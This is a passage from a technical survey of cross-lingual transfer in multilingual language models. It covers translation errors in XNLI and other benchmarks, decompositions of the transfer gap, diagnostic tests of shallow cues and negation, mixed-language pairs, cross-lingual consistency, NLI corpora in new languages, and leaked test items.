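Losing word overlap doesn't change the meaning of a pair, but some of XNLI's translations are wrong, and these errors are concentrated in the languages with the least text. In one Hindi item, the English hypothesis "He said they were done speaking" contradicts a premise in which a man promises to phone back in an hour. In the Hindi version, he said that they *were speaking*. XLM-R answered "entailment", which was scored as an error. In an Urdu item, the premise is that some people didn't want to stay captive. The hypothesis should have been that they had been captured and wanted to escape, but the translator wrote that they might be captured at times and wanted to avoid it.

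Agrawal and colleagues had shown by relabelling that machine translations kept the Hindi and Urdu labels better than XNLI's human translations did. They also proposed a check that needs no relabelling. They fine-tuned XLM-R on the English data and tested it in each language on both XNLI's human translations and Google Translate's versions of the same English items. If the human translations were sound, the model shouldn't do much better on the machine translations. With machine translations, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 85.3% in French and from 84.8% to 85.9% in Spanish. It rose more in Hindi (77.2% to 82.1%), Swahili (72.7% to 77.3%) and Urdu (74.0% to 81.8%). The Hindi and Urdu results agree with the relabelling.

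The same check also revealed problems in PAWS-X, a test in which a model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases. XLM-R's accuracy in Korean was 4.9 points higher on machine translations than on human ones, though the difference was small in French and Spanish. Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that the human translators of MLQA had introduced errors.

A model can score better on machine translations even when the human translations are correct. Machine translation is usually more literal, as Agrawal and colleagues point out, and a single program tends to translate "car" the same way in both sentences. Machine translations may therefore keep word overlap that separate human translators lose. A better score could reflect either errors in the human translations or this lost overlap, so native readers need to confirm any errors the check suggests.

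### How much of the gap is left

Agrawal and colleagues' results also show how the gap shrinks as each problem is addressed. The first row of the table is the usual measurement. The second replaces the human-translated test set with the machine-translated one, and the third also trains XLM-R on English that has been translated into Spanish and back.

| Transfer gap (points) | French | Hindi | Urdu | Swahili | Average of 14 |
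|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data, human-translated test | 5.8 | 12.1 | 15.3 | 16.6 | 9.4 |
| Original training data, machine-translated test | 4.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 5.7 |
| Back-translated training data, machine-translated test | 2.6 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 10.3 | 4.5 |

From the first row to the last, the average gap shrinks by about half and the Urdu gap by nearly 60%. XLM-R's pretraining is identical in all three rows, so better knowledge of Urdu doesn't explain the drop. More than 60% of the Swahili gap remains, which suggests that weaknesses in the model matter more for Swahili than weaknesses in the test.

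Agrawal and colleagues report a larger reduction in the average gap, from about 7 points to 2.7, with gaps of 3.8 for Swahili and 3.1 for Urdu. Those figures come from items that a program had translated into the target language and then back into English. Because the model was reading English, they show how little meaning the program lost in translation, not how well XLM-R reads Swahili.

The remaining 4.5 points aren't a clean measure of the model either. Literal machine translations could make the test easier than natural text, which would hide some of the model's weakness. Machine translations also contain errors, which would exaggerate it. Wang and Hu (2026), in *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically*, found a way to catch some of these errors without knowing the language. They took English premises from a reasoning benchmark, reversed each one by adding or removing "not", and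 translated both versions separately. If the two translations are identical, at least one is wrong. Three translation models produced identical Swahili translations for 63, 113 and 67 of 710 pairs, compared with at most five in Spanish. One model gave the same Swahili sentence for a refrigerator that causes ham to cook and one that doesn't. Automatic quality checks missed many of these failures. A common measure of similarity between sentences in different languages accepted both translations in 78 of the 113 cases.

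These rates probably don't apply directly to XNLI, because the premises were short template sentences, some with underscores, and Google Translate wasn't among the three models. But they suggest that some of Swahili's remaining gap comes from the test itself.

Artetxe and colleagues (2023) give a formula that divides the gap into four parts, using only English test data and a translation program. In the formula, acc(A, B) is a model's accuracy after training on A and testing on B, where A and B can be the original English (en), its machine translation into the target language (tr), or the translation back into English (bt).

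Information lost in translation = [acc(en, en) − acc(bt, bt)] / 2
Mismatch between original and translated text = [acc(bt, bt) − acc(en, bt)] / 2
Weaker grasp of the target language = acc(en, en) − acc(tr, tr) − information lost
Poor alignment between languages = acc(tr, tr) − acc(en, tr) − mismatch

The method halves the parts for information lost and mismatch because back-translation involves two translations, and it assumes that each causes half the drop in accuracy. The four parts add up to acc(en, en) − acc(en, tr), which is the gap on a machine-translated test. With invented figures of 90 for acc(en, en), 86 for acc(bt, bt), 82 for acc(en, bt), 84 for acc(tr, tr) and 79 for acc(en, tr), the gap is 11 points. Information lost and mismatch come to 2 points each, weaker grasp to 4 and poor alignment to 3, so translation would account for 4 of the 11 points.

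Across six tasks and fifteen languages, the mismatch between original and translated text was largest on XNLI. In most tasks, poor alignment between languages mattered much less than XLM-R's weaker representation of the target language, a problem that grew sharply in languages with little text, such as Oromo and Uyghur. For the shared-meaning account, this suggests that XLM-R's representations of other languages align reasonably well with its representation of English, but are weaker for languages with little text.

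### Translation errors in other benchmarks

Large language models now score above 90% on many translated tests, so a few bad items can account for most of what looks like a language gap. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found this in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, which examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professionals had translated from English into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, even though French has abundant text. Some translations had changed the problem. One German question asked how many girls *were* in the scouts, while the English asked how many were not.

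The scoring program was also at fault. Some French answers used a full stop to separate thousands, and the program read 2.000 as 2.

| GPT-5 on MGSM | English (%) | French (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions, original scoring | 97.6 | 80.0 | 17.6 |
| Original questions, improved scoring | 97.6 | 90.0 | 7.6 |
| Corrected questions, original scoring | 99.6 | 88.0 | 11.6 |
| Corrected questions, improved scoring | 99.6 | 98.4 | 1.2 |

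More than half of the French gap therefore had nothing to do with translation. The last row also needs some caution because of how Peter and colleagues corrected the questions. They looked for faulty questions among those that most of the strong models got wrong, then retranslated or reworded them until models could solve them. This procedure is bound to bring strong models close to 100% in every language, and it might also remove questions that were legitimately hard. Weaker models, on which the procedure depended less, kept most of their gaps in Swahili. GPT OSS 20B's gap fell from 22.0 points to 18.4, and Gemma 3 12B's from 13.2 to 12.0.

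*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) tested twelve models on a reasoning benchmark other than XNLI. The only two scores of 0% were in Bengali and Chinese, and both came from a translation defect. Someone reading only the Chinese version couldn't have reached the official answer.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, tried to estimate how much a translation error usually lowers a model's accuracy. They took questions on general knowledge, science and mathematics that DeepL had translated into European languages, and used language models to mark the translation errors. They then fitted a regression to about 5,000 answers from eight other models. It predicts whether a model gets a translated question right from whether the translation contains an error, whether the English original has a flaw,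 and whether the same model solved the original. It also adjusts for differences between languages, datasets and models.

A translation with at least one marked error went with a 6 to 8 point lower chance of a correct answer. Among questions that the model had solved in English, the difference was 6 to 11 points. GPT-5.2, the best of the error markers, found errors in translations behind 63% of the answers, and the estimated cost with its markings was 6.76 points, so the overall loss is roughly

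0.63 × 6.76 ≈ 4.3 points

The estimate depends on the error markings, and even GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately with professional translators on where the errors were. The design is also correlational. Sentences that are hard to translate may be hard to answer for other reasons, though controlling for the English result should remove much of that effect.

Translation errors barely changed the ranking of the eight models because they lowered every model's score by a similar amount. Translated tests can therefore be unreliable for measuring the size of a language gap but still rank models in roughly the right order.

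Some faults raise scores instead. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes how translating a question and its answer options separately can give the answer away through grammatical gender. If a French question says that something was too big and puts "big" in the masculine, a model can rule out the answer "suitcase", which is feminine in French, without understanding the question. Other faults break the question itself. Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) audited a suite of tests in twenty European languages in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*. In HellaSwag, where a model chooses the right ending for a short passage, 327 of the 10,042 questions had an empty answer option in at least one language.

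Even a translation with no errors keeps the subject matter of the original test. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) compared translated versions of MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, with seven tests written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian or Lithuanian. They ranked 29 models on both tests in each pair and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For a Swedish set of university entrance and professional exams, tau was 0.89, which means that about 95% of model pairs were in the same order in both rankings. For a test of facts about Sweden, tau was 0.51, which means that about 75% were.

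Strong models tend to do well on everything, so some of that agreement would exist between any two tests. Thellmann and her co-workers checked whether the translated score predicted the native one better than model size and a reading-comprehension score alone. It did so reliably for four of the seven tests, less reliably for two, and not detectably for the Swedish facts. That test is also the only one that requires a written answer instead of a choice between options, so the disagreement may come from the format as well as from the Swedish content.

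## Diagnostic tests: kinds of inference, shallow cues and mixed-language pairs

Better translations make the transfer gap more accurate, but the gap is still an average over very different inferences. XLM-R's average gap on the original test is 9.4 points. A model that lost about nine points on every kind of inference would have that gap. So would one that lost 2 points on 80% of the items and 40 on the rest:

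0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 9.6

A model could be nearly as accurate in other languages as in English on every kind of inference except one, where it might perform close to chance. Researchers distinguish such models from others with diagnostic tests, whose items isolate one ability or one shortcut.

### Items sorted by the reasoning they need

An earlier project, TaxiNLI, tagged 10,071 English MultiNLI pairs with the kinds of reasoning they require. Its fifteen tags cover language (such as word meaning and sentence structure), logic (such as negation, quantifiers and cause) and knowledge of the world, and one pair can have several. K, Sathe and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Effects of Reasoning Types on Cross-Lingual Transfer Performance*, translated these pairs into nine languages with Bing's translator to create TaxiXNLI. They fine-tuned mBERT and the smaller, base version of XLM-R on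 English MultiNLI, then computed the gap for each group of tags, averaged over the nine languages.

| Transfer gap (points) | mBERT | XLM-R base |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure (syntactic) | 18.2 | 12.7 |
| Word meaning (lexical) | 20.5 | 12.4 |
| Quantifiers, conditionals, comparisons | 18.5 | 12.4 |
| Factivity (whether "she knows that..." implies it is true) | 18.2 | 11.5 |
| "And" and "or" (Boolean) | 19.7 | 11.3 |
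| Knowledge | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| Space, time, relations, coreference | 15.1 | 10.3 |
| Cause | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Negation | 18.4 | 8.1 |

XLM-R's gaps all lie within five points of each other, so no group drops sharply as in the invented example. XLM-R was pretrained on far more text than mBERT, and its negation gap is less than half of mBERT's, but its knowledge gap is only about a point smaller.

A small gap between English and other languages can have different causes. English BERT models do poorly on causal items, so XLM-R probably has less accuracy to lose on them in other languages. Negation is easy in English and stays fairly easy elsewhere. K, Sathe and colleagues suggest this is because most languages have a few standard negation words, which a model can match with "not" and "never". The exception is Swahili, to which negation transferred poorly. Swahili often builds negation into the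 verb, so that "I am not singing" is the single word *siimbi*, and XLM-R saw little Swahili text from which to learn the pattern. A model could produce these results by matching negation words, without working out how negation affects the rest of the sentence.

The Bing translations are noisy. Native speakers checked 200 items in each of three languages. They judged 36.8% of the Swahili items wholly garbled and another 39.8% partly garbled, compared with 8.9% and 18.4% in Hindi. In Spanish, 38.3% were partly garbled. The Swahili gaps therefore reflect translation errors as well as the models themselves.

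The tags are also unreliable. When the same native speakers retagged the translated items, they left out 32% to 44% of the tags that the English annotators had assigned. Agreement, measured by F1 (where 1 is a perfect match), was only 0.21 to 0.25. Garbled translations explain part of this, because annotators were told not to tag pairs of unrelated sentences. But people also reason differently about the same pair. For the premise "I'm from New York" and the hypothesis "I'm from Texas", the Swahili annotator thought about distance and chose the spatial tag, while the English annotator relied on world knowledge.

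K, Sathe and colleagues responded by tagging 1,435 items from XNLI itself, which has human translations. Negation again transferred best, except in Swahili. The set is small, with only 61 causal items, and 650 items received none of the six tags. The order of the categories is suggestive, but differences of a point or two between them mean little.

### Chinese tests for a model trained in English

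Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) built 17 Chinese challenge sets for *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models*. The sets contain 43,364 pairs in four groups: a Chinese version of HANS, stress tests, diagnostics written by linguists, and logic problems generated from templates. They compared XLM-R, fine-tuned only on English, with RoBERTa models pretrained and fine-tuned only on Chinese.

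Trained on 1.3 million pairs from four English corpora, XLM-R beat the best Chinese RoBERTa in three of the four groups. Trained on MultiNLI alone (390,000 pairs), it won only on the linguists' diagnostics. The largest Chinese training set had 440,000 pairs, so part of the English advantage comes from having more data. On an ordinary test set written in Chinese, the Chinese model beat XLM-R, 79.1% to 73.7%.

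The most interesting results come from five diagnostics on features particular to Chinese, which no English training example could have taught.

| Accuracy (%) | Chinese RoBERTa, best version per row | XLM-R, MultiNLI machine-translated into Chinese | XLM-R, MultiNLI in English | XLM-R, four English corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-character idioms | 68.0 | 62.3 | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| Dropped subjects and objects | 83.0 | 71.9 | 86.4 | 87.4 |
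| Classifiers (words between a number and a noun) | 67.6 | 61.2 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| Time of an event | 77.5 | 59.7 | 70.8 | 75.7 |
| Non-core arguments | 59.4 | 50.4 | 57.5 | 56.2 |

XLM-R trained on English scores highest in the first three rows. The two middle columns are the fairest comparison, because they use the same model and examples and differ only in the language of the training data. Of these two, English training scores 7 to 15 points higher in all five rows. Machine translation errors must account for some of that gap.

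Correct answers on the idiom examples are hard to explain by surface cues. One idiom literally means "hit the grass and startle the snake" and describes someone who carelessly puts an enemy on guard. The linguists wrote a premise that made the figurative meaning clear. The entailed hypothesis paraphrases that meaning, while the other hypotheses take the idiom literally. Word overlap, if it helps at all, should favour a literal hypothesis. To choose correctly, XLM-R has to use something it learned about the idiom from Chinese text, and a classifier trained on English sentences has to be able to use that information, which is roughly what the shared-meaning account predicts.

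The small size of the tests limits the evidence. There are 251 idiom pairs and 139 classifier pairs, so the 4.2-point lead on classifiers comes to about six pairs. Even the best-scoring model gets a quarter of the idiom pairs wrong.

The average score on the logic problems again obscures large differences between types. English-trained XLM-R scored 92.3% on counting problems, such as whether someone who hugged only three named people hugged more than ten. On Boolean problems it scored 33.4%, about chance level. Chinese RoBERTa scored between 33% and 38% on the Boolean problems, so the weakness seems to come from ordinary NLI training data in either language rather than from a failure to transfer.

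### Shallow cues learned in English

The same experiments give good evidence that a shortcut transfers. Chinese HANS copies the test by McCoy and colleagues, with 1,941 pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. For example, it pairs the premise "We left the bank clerk in the cinema" with the hypothesis "The bank clerk left us in the cinema". Chinese speakers scored 98%.

On Chinese pairs whose hypothesis is made of the premise's words, XLM-R fine-tuned on English MultiNLI was right every time the hypothesis follows, but only 53.9% of the time when it doesn't. Fine-tuning on the four English corpora raised the second figure to 57.8%. The model had learned from English examples that such a hypothesis usually follows, and it applied this rule to Chinese. Doing so takes almost no knowledge of Chinese, since a model only has to detect repeated characters. Training in Chinese didn't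 remove the bias either. The best Chinese RoBERTa scored 99.7% when the hypothesis follows and 60.9% when it doesn't, and 79.5% of the pairs with this kind of overlap in its training corpus are entailments.

XLM-R seems to combine the cue with some sensitivity to who did what. If it relied on the cue alone, the second figures would be near zero, as BERT's often were on English HANS.

To test how models handle negation, Hartmann, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2021) edited XNLI items in English, German, French, Bulgarian and Chinese for *A Multilingual Benchmark for Probing Negation-Awareness with Minimal Pairs*. They took sentences with a single negation, removed it, repaired the grammar and labelled the new pair. Sometimes the label changes. Without its "not", the premise "My grandfather was not a nice man" no longer contradicts a hypothesis that he was the nicest guy you'll ever meet. In other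 pairs the negation is irrelevant, such as one where it concerns whether some rabbis were impressed by certain signs, but the label depends only on whether they saw them. Removing the negation left the label unchanged in 28% to 33% of the English, German, French and Bulgarian pairs and in 47% of the Chinese ones.

The multilingual model often labelled the original pair correctly and the edited pair wrongly, even where the negation had been irrelevant. Its correct answers on the originals are therefore weaker evidence that it understands negation than they seem. Contradiction is by far the most common label among the originals in all five languages, so a model that links negation words with contradiction would often be right without working out what the negation changes.

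Hu and colleagues found that adding a negation had a weaker effect. They attached an irrelevant statement, such as "true is not false", to Chinese hypotheses. English-trained XLM-R scored only 54% to 55% on these pairs, but its score was within about a point of this when the added statement contained no negation. The extra irrelevant words hurt accuracy far more than the negation did, perhaps because they lower the share of the hypothesis that repeats the premise.

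*XNLIeu* (2024), which extends XNLI to Basque, compares word overlap in three Basque test sets. In the two translated from English, one by people and one by machine, entailed hypotheses overlap most with their premises, as they do in English. In the third, written originally in Basque, contradictions overlap with their premises about as much as entailments do. Using word overlap as a cue therefore helps a model more on the translated sets.

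*AmericasNLI* (2021) reports hypothesis-only scores for XNLI items translated into Indigenous languages of the Americas, which were rare or absent in the models' pretraining data. The best classifier reached 44.2% without the premise, compared with 33.3% for guessing. In five of the languages, when the test items were translated into English, accuracy was higher with the hypothesis alone than with both sentences. But nearly all the models that used zero-shot transfer or translate-train did better with the premise, so they had learned something beyond cues in the hypothesis.

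Rajaee and Monz (2024), in *Analyzing the Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Language Models*, shuffled the words of every English training sentence, fine-tuned mBERT on the result and tested it on normal sentences. The model's average accuracy on XNLI fell only from 65.7% to 63.8%. On PAWS-X, where paraphrases and non-paraphrases contain nearly the same words, it fell from 81.4% to 55.4%, near the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

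They describe the shuffled task as nonsensical and conclude that models transfer mostly artifacts and biases. "Nonsensical" goes too far, because mBERT can still learn real relations between words from shuffled data. A shuffled sentence about dogs still contains "dogs", and mBERT has already learned in pretraining that "dogs" and "animals" are related. The result does show that mBERT can get almost all of its XNLI score without learning anything about word order from the task.

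### A premise in one language, a hypothesis in another

In a mixed XNLI pair, such as an Arabic premise with a Spanish hypothesis, the two sentences share almost no words except names and numbers. A model that relies on word overlap should therefore miss more entailments.

The first full test of mixed-language pairs used LASER, the encoder trained to translate. An appendix to *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond* gives its accuracy for all 225 combinations of premise and hypothesis languages. With a French premise, LASER scored 72.1% on Spanish hypotheses and 70.4% on Chinese ones. The weaker of the two languages seemed to limit accuracy, and the distance between them mattered little. Rajaee and Monz later ran the same kind of test on three encoders that read both sentences together, including InfoXLM, which had also been trained on translated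 sentences.

| Average XNLI accuracy (%) | Same language | Mixed languages | Drop | Trained on translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 65.7 | 54.5 | 11.2 | No |
| XLM-R base | 74.2 | 64.8 | 9.4 | No |
| InfoXLM | 75.4 | 70.3 | 5.1 | Yes |
| LASER | 70.2 | 68.0 | 2.2 | Yes |

LASER scores four points below XLM-R base when both sentences are in the same language and three points above it when they are in different languages. LASER encodes the two sentences separately, so it gains little from overlap between them and loses little when the languages differ. mBERT's 54.5% is about what a hypothesis-only classifier scores on English MultiNLI.

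mBERT's errors fall almost entirely on one label. On mixed pairs, its accuracy on entailments dropped from 61.3% to 22.3%, while its accuracy on the other two labels taken together rose slightly, from 67.3% to 70.5%. With Swahili in the pair, it recognised only 8.3% of the entailments. Rajaee and Monz suspect the overlap cue working in reverse, since in MultiNLI a hypothesis that shares few words with its premise usually doesn't follow from it. They also suggest that the model may be reacting to the difference in language itself. That would fit the finding by Liu and colleagues that mBERT's vectors contain a marker of the language as well as something like a meaning. Two sentences with the same meaning would then look different to the classifier.

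One objection is that the models had not been trained on mixed-language pairs. Rajaee and Monz therefore fine-tuned mBERT on Spanish premises with German hypotheses. Accuracy on that combination rose from 61.8% to 76.4%, but accuracy on German premises with Spanish hypotheses fell from 65.3% to 43.1%. The average over all combinations barely changed. If the classifier relied on meanings shared by Spanish and German, swapping the languages should have made little difference.

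These results are evidence against the idea that pretraining on raw text alone produces fully shared representations, but they don't show that only artifacts transfer. XLM-R base still scored 64.8% on mixed pairs, about ten points above the English hypothesis-only baseline, and most of those pairs don't include English. Training on translations closes much of the remaining gap, although Rajaee and Monz found that InfoXLM improved mainly on pairs that include English.

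Evidence on language models is thinner. In *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2025) generated English pairs from templates about quantifiers, machine-translated them into Arabic, German, French, Hindi and Swahili, and prompted six small open models with every language combination. They report that mixing languages doesn't hurt and sometimes helps.

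Most of the scores are too low to show that mixing languages helps. Llama 3 8B scored about 30% in every setting, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. Gemma 7B scored 17.0% in English and 32.9% with English premises and Hindi hypotheses, so its gain only brought it up to about chance. The scoring also counted an answer as wrong unless it matched the label exactly, which may explain some of the scores below chance. Two models clearly beat chance in English, Fanar-9B with 65.1% and Phi-4 with 43%, and both did worse whenever English was combined with another language.

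*Cross-Document Cross-Lingual NLI via RST-Enhanced Graph Fusion and Interpretability Prediction* (2025) reports a similar result for longer texts. Its test requires inferences across documents in different languages, and a hypothesis-only classifier scores only 36%. Qwen3-8B, the best language model given a few worked examples, reached an F1 score of 59.9 on the mixed-language version and 67.3 on the all-English version. These are all modest models by late-2026 standards, and the newest systems may well show a much smaller drop.

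### The same item in two languages

Mixed-language pairs test whether a model can relate a premise in one language to a hypothesis in another. Item-by-item consistency shows whether the model gives the same answer to an item in both languages, which accuracy scores don't measure.

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Separating form and meaning*, measured how consistently GPT-3.5-turbo answered XNLI items in English, German and Chinese. The model itself translated each item and the instruction, and they counted how often its answer stayed the same.

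| XNLI answers unchanged (%) | Instruction and item translated | Instruction only | Item only |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 74 | 81 | 76 |
| English to Chinese | 67 | 77 | 71 |
| German to English | 63 | 69 | 81 |
| Chinese to English | 67 | 79 | 72 |

To see how good 74% is, suppose a model is right on 70% of the English items and 60% of the German ones, and its successes in the two languages are unrelated. If its errors divide evenly between the two wrong labels, its answers agree on

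0.7 × 0.6 + (0.3 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.48

or 48% of the items. GPT-3.5-turbo was well above that and well below full agreement. The excess over 48% isn't all evidence of a shared procedure, because some items are easy in any language, and two quite separate procedures would both get them right.

Changing only the language of the instruction altered 19% to 31% of the answers, so a good part of the inconsistency did not come from how the model understood the premise and hypothesis. Some of it came from the model's translations. For instance, "entails" became "covers" when the model translated the Chinese instruction into English. Ohmer and colleagues also generated the model's output with a little randomness, which would change a few answers even without translation.

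Newer work on consistency mostly uses questions about facts. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, takes the questions that a model answers correctly in at least one of two languages and counts how many it answers correctly in both:

consistency = right in both languages / right in at least one

Given XLM-R's accuracy on English and French XNLI, its consistency between the two languages could be anywhere from 73% to 94%. In *MultiLoKo*, even the best models had a consistency below 50%. Consistency should be higher on NLI, because an NLI item supplies most of the information needed to answer it, whereas a model may know a local fact only from text in one language.

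*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how three open models rank the possible answers to a question in different languages. On a scale where 100 means identical rankings, the models scored 35 to 42 on facts, 58 to 63 on common sense and 65 to 67 on school and professional subjects. The most reliable remedy was to train a model directly to rank answers alike in every language, which raised these scores by 6 to 20 points. Accuracy didn't always improve too, since a model can become more consistent by making the same mistakes in every language. When Gemma 3 4B was trained on English and one other language at a time, its consistency on the school and professional questions rose by 12.1 points, but its accuracy fell by 0.4.

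## NLI corpora in more languages, translated and native

XNLI includes only languages in XLM-R's pretraining data, which leaves out most of the world's languages. Even Swahili, the XNLI language with the least text, has 1.6 GB in that data. To extend NLI to more languages, some researchers translate XNLI's items and copy the labels, so they can compare scores in Quechua and French, for example, on the same sentences. Others build pairs from text originally written in the language, which they then have to label.

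### Translating XNLI again

Most of the new languages come from translated corpora. *AmericasNLI* covers ten Indigenous languages of Latin America. *IndicXNLI* (Aggarwal, Gupta and Kunchukuttan, 2022) added eleven Indian languages, and *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) added fifteen African ones in a set called AfriXNLI. Htet and Dras added Myanmar, and XNLIeu added Basque. *XNLI 2.0* (Upadhyay and Upadhya, 2023) kept XNLI's languages but retranslated everything, including the training data, with Google Translate.

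| Corpus | New languages | Translators | Test items per language | Quality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmericasNLI | 10 | People, working from Spanish | 738 to 750 | One annotator relabelled 450 Bribri items and matched 76% |
| IndicXNLI | 11 | A translation program | 5,010 | Two raters per language scored 100 sentences |
| AfriXNLI | 15 | Professionals, working from English or French | 600 | Coordinators corrected poor translations before paying |
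| Myanmar XNLI | 1 | Volunteers, working from English | 5,010 | Experts revised the set; annotators matched 63% of 100 labels |
| XNLI 2.0 | None | Google Translate | 5,010 | The researchers compared sample sentences |

The IndicXNLI raters scored how well each translated sentence kept the meaning of its English source, and the average scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 out of 1. The raters did not check whether each sentence pair's label was still correct after translation.

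For the Myanmar set, the volunteers first checked one another's files and missed many mistakes, such as confusing "reach" meaning "arrive" with "reach" meaning "contact". People with stronger English then revised the whole set. These corrections raised accuracy about as much as Htet and Dras's best method for adding training examples, which gained up to two points. Their guidelines told translators to avoid idiomatic translation and choose Myanmar words that line up with the English ones. This protects the label but produces sentences a Myanmar writer might never write.

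The smaller version of XLM-R, fine-tuned on English, averaged 73.1% accuracy on XNLI's original test set and 76.6% on the XNLI 2.0 version. Urdu rose from 65.0% to 73.7% and Hindi from 68.6% to 75.1%. The average transfer gap shrank by 3.8 points, and Agrawal and colleagues later measured almost the same reduction when they replaced the human translations with machine ones. In both cases, the gap may have shrunk because literal machine translations are easier. Machine translations also still contain errors. Upadhyay and Upadhya give the example of a sentence about a broken walkman. Its old Swahili translation was gibberish, and the new one is fluent but appears to treat the walkman as a person.

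### Languages that the model has never seen

*AmericasNLI* tests the smaller version of XLM-R on ten languages missing from its pretraining text. After fine-tuning on English, the model averaged 74.2% on XNLI's fifteen languages and 38.5% on these ten, where guessing scores 33.3%. It scored 33.4% without the premise, so the roughly five-point gain comes from comparing the two sentences. Word overlap between them could explain that gain, so the result is little evidence of meaning shared across languages.

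The researchers tried two remedies. They continued XLM-R's pretraining on text in each language, which raised the average to about 44%. For a fair comparison with translation, they used only the text that had also trained their translation models, so more text might have helped further. Only a few languages gained much. Quechua rose from 37.2% to 61.8%, while Bribri, a language of about 7,000 speakers in Costa Rica, fell slightly. The other remedy, translate-train, reached 49.1% although the translations were very poor. None scored above 3.3 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The same approach reached 44.2% without the premise, so much of what the models learned from the bad translations was probably which hypothesis words go with which label.

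Aggarwal and colleagues provide a neater comparison. mBERT's pretraining text included Bengali but neither Assamese nor Odia.

| mBERT accuracy (%) | Bengali | Assamese | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on English | 57 | 51 | 34 |
| Fine-tuned on data translated into the language | 67 | 71 | 35 |
| Fine-tuned on English, then on the language | 70 | 67 | 39 |
| Test items translated into English | 75 | 62 | 60 |

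mBERT does almost as well on Assamese as on languages in its pretraining data, but it stays close to chance on Odia even after training on nearly 400,000 Odia examples. The Odia items are usable, since mBERT scores 60% on them after machine translation into English. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to script. Assamese uses nearly the same script as Bengali, while Odia has a script that no other language in the set uses. mBERT's vocabulary probably has few or no pieces for spelling Odia words.

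Some other scores near 33% in these experiments seem to come from failed training runs. For example, XLM-R, which did see Odia in pretraining, scored 67% on it after English fine-tuning but 32% after Odia fine-tuning. A failed run probably doesn't explain mBERT's Odia scores, because they stayed low in every setup that tested it on Odia text.

In the controlled experiments, encoders transferred well between two languages with no strings in common, but they had been trained on plenty of text in both. When a model has had no training text in a language, transfer seems to depend mainly on strings shared with a related language it was trained on. A familiar alphabet isn't enough, since models transferred poorly to the ten languages of AmericasNLI even though all are written in Latin letters. Assamese also shares much of its vocabulary and grammar with Bengali.

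### Broken items and leaked items

AfriXNLI evaluated both large language models and encoders. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored 89.2% in English and averaged 64.3% in sixteen African languages, including Swahili. An encoder pretrained on text in all of these languages and fine-tuned on English averaged slightly higher, at 65.7%. Both models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

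All five models for which Adelani and colleagues report detailed results scored between 31.5% and 33.5% in Lingala, a Central African language, whether they were given the Lingala items or English translations. Adelani and colleagues note that the weakest languages, including Lingala, have very little text on the web. But GPT-4o's scores on the same benchmark's other two tests, which cover school and professional knowledge and mathematics word problems, don't fit that explanation.

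| GPT-4o accuracy (%) | Yoruba | Lingala | Twi | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 64.5 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 52.7 |
| Knowledge questions | 61.2 | 61.0 | 43.2 | 37.8 |
| Mathematics | 62.0 | 51.2 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

GPT-4o clearly read Lingala better than Twi or Wolof, but it scored at chance on NLI only in Lingala. A likely cause is that the sentences and labels in the Lingala file don't match, perhaps because some rows are out of order, though this is a guess. Leaving Lingala out would raise GPT-4o's average across the African languages by about two points.

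Training on a dataset can also expose a model to examples in sets translated from it. In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, Ogunade (2026) found 1,047 of AfriXNLI's 1,050 English pairs word for word in XNLI. Developers often train the NLI models they release on part of XNLI. Ogunade tested three such models without further training.

| Accuracy (%) | English, development | English, test | Swahili, development | Swahili, test | Fifteen other African languages, test |
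|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 88.7 | 76.0 | 89.1 | 62.2 | 41.0 |
| mDeBERTa | 100.0 | 89.0 | 99.3 | 74.2 | 54.5 |
| XLM-R large | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 52.3 |

MiniLM's and mDeBERTa's developers say they trained the models on XNLI's development set, which explains why both score so much higher on it than on the test set. XLM-R's perfect English test score suggests that its training data included the test set too, although its developer doesn't specify. If so, much of the 48-point transfer gap between its 100% in English and its 52.3% in the other languages would reflect memorised English answers.

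Ogunade therefore excluded English, French and Swahili and recommends comparing development and test scores before trusting any translated benchmark. Even the remaining languages are partly contaminated, because the models were trained on the same pairs in other languages. A model that transfers well may answer a Yoruba item correctly because it was trained on the French version.

### Corpora written in the language

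Besides Artetxe and colleagues' Spanish test, directly annotated corpora include OCNLI for Chinese, IndoNLI for Indonesian and a Japanese corpus of realistic texts. Hu and colleagues' Chinese model beat the English-trained XLM-R on OCNLI. *BNLI* (2025), which presents a refined Bengali corpus, cites dedicated NLI corpora for Persian, Vietnamese, Arabic and Polish.

Writing an NLI corpus from scratch is expensive. Aggarwal and colleagues call it the ideal strategy but say they couldn't afford it for eleven languages. A language model can do part of the work. For the Turkish NLI data in *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025), a model wrote a hypothesis to fit each requested label, and people then rejected unnatural phrasing and corrected labels.

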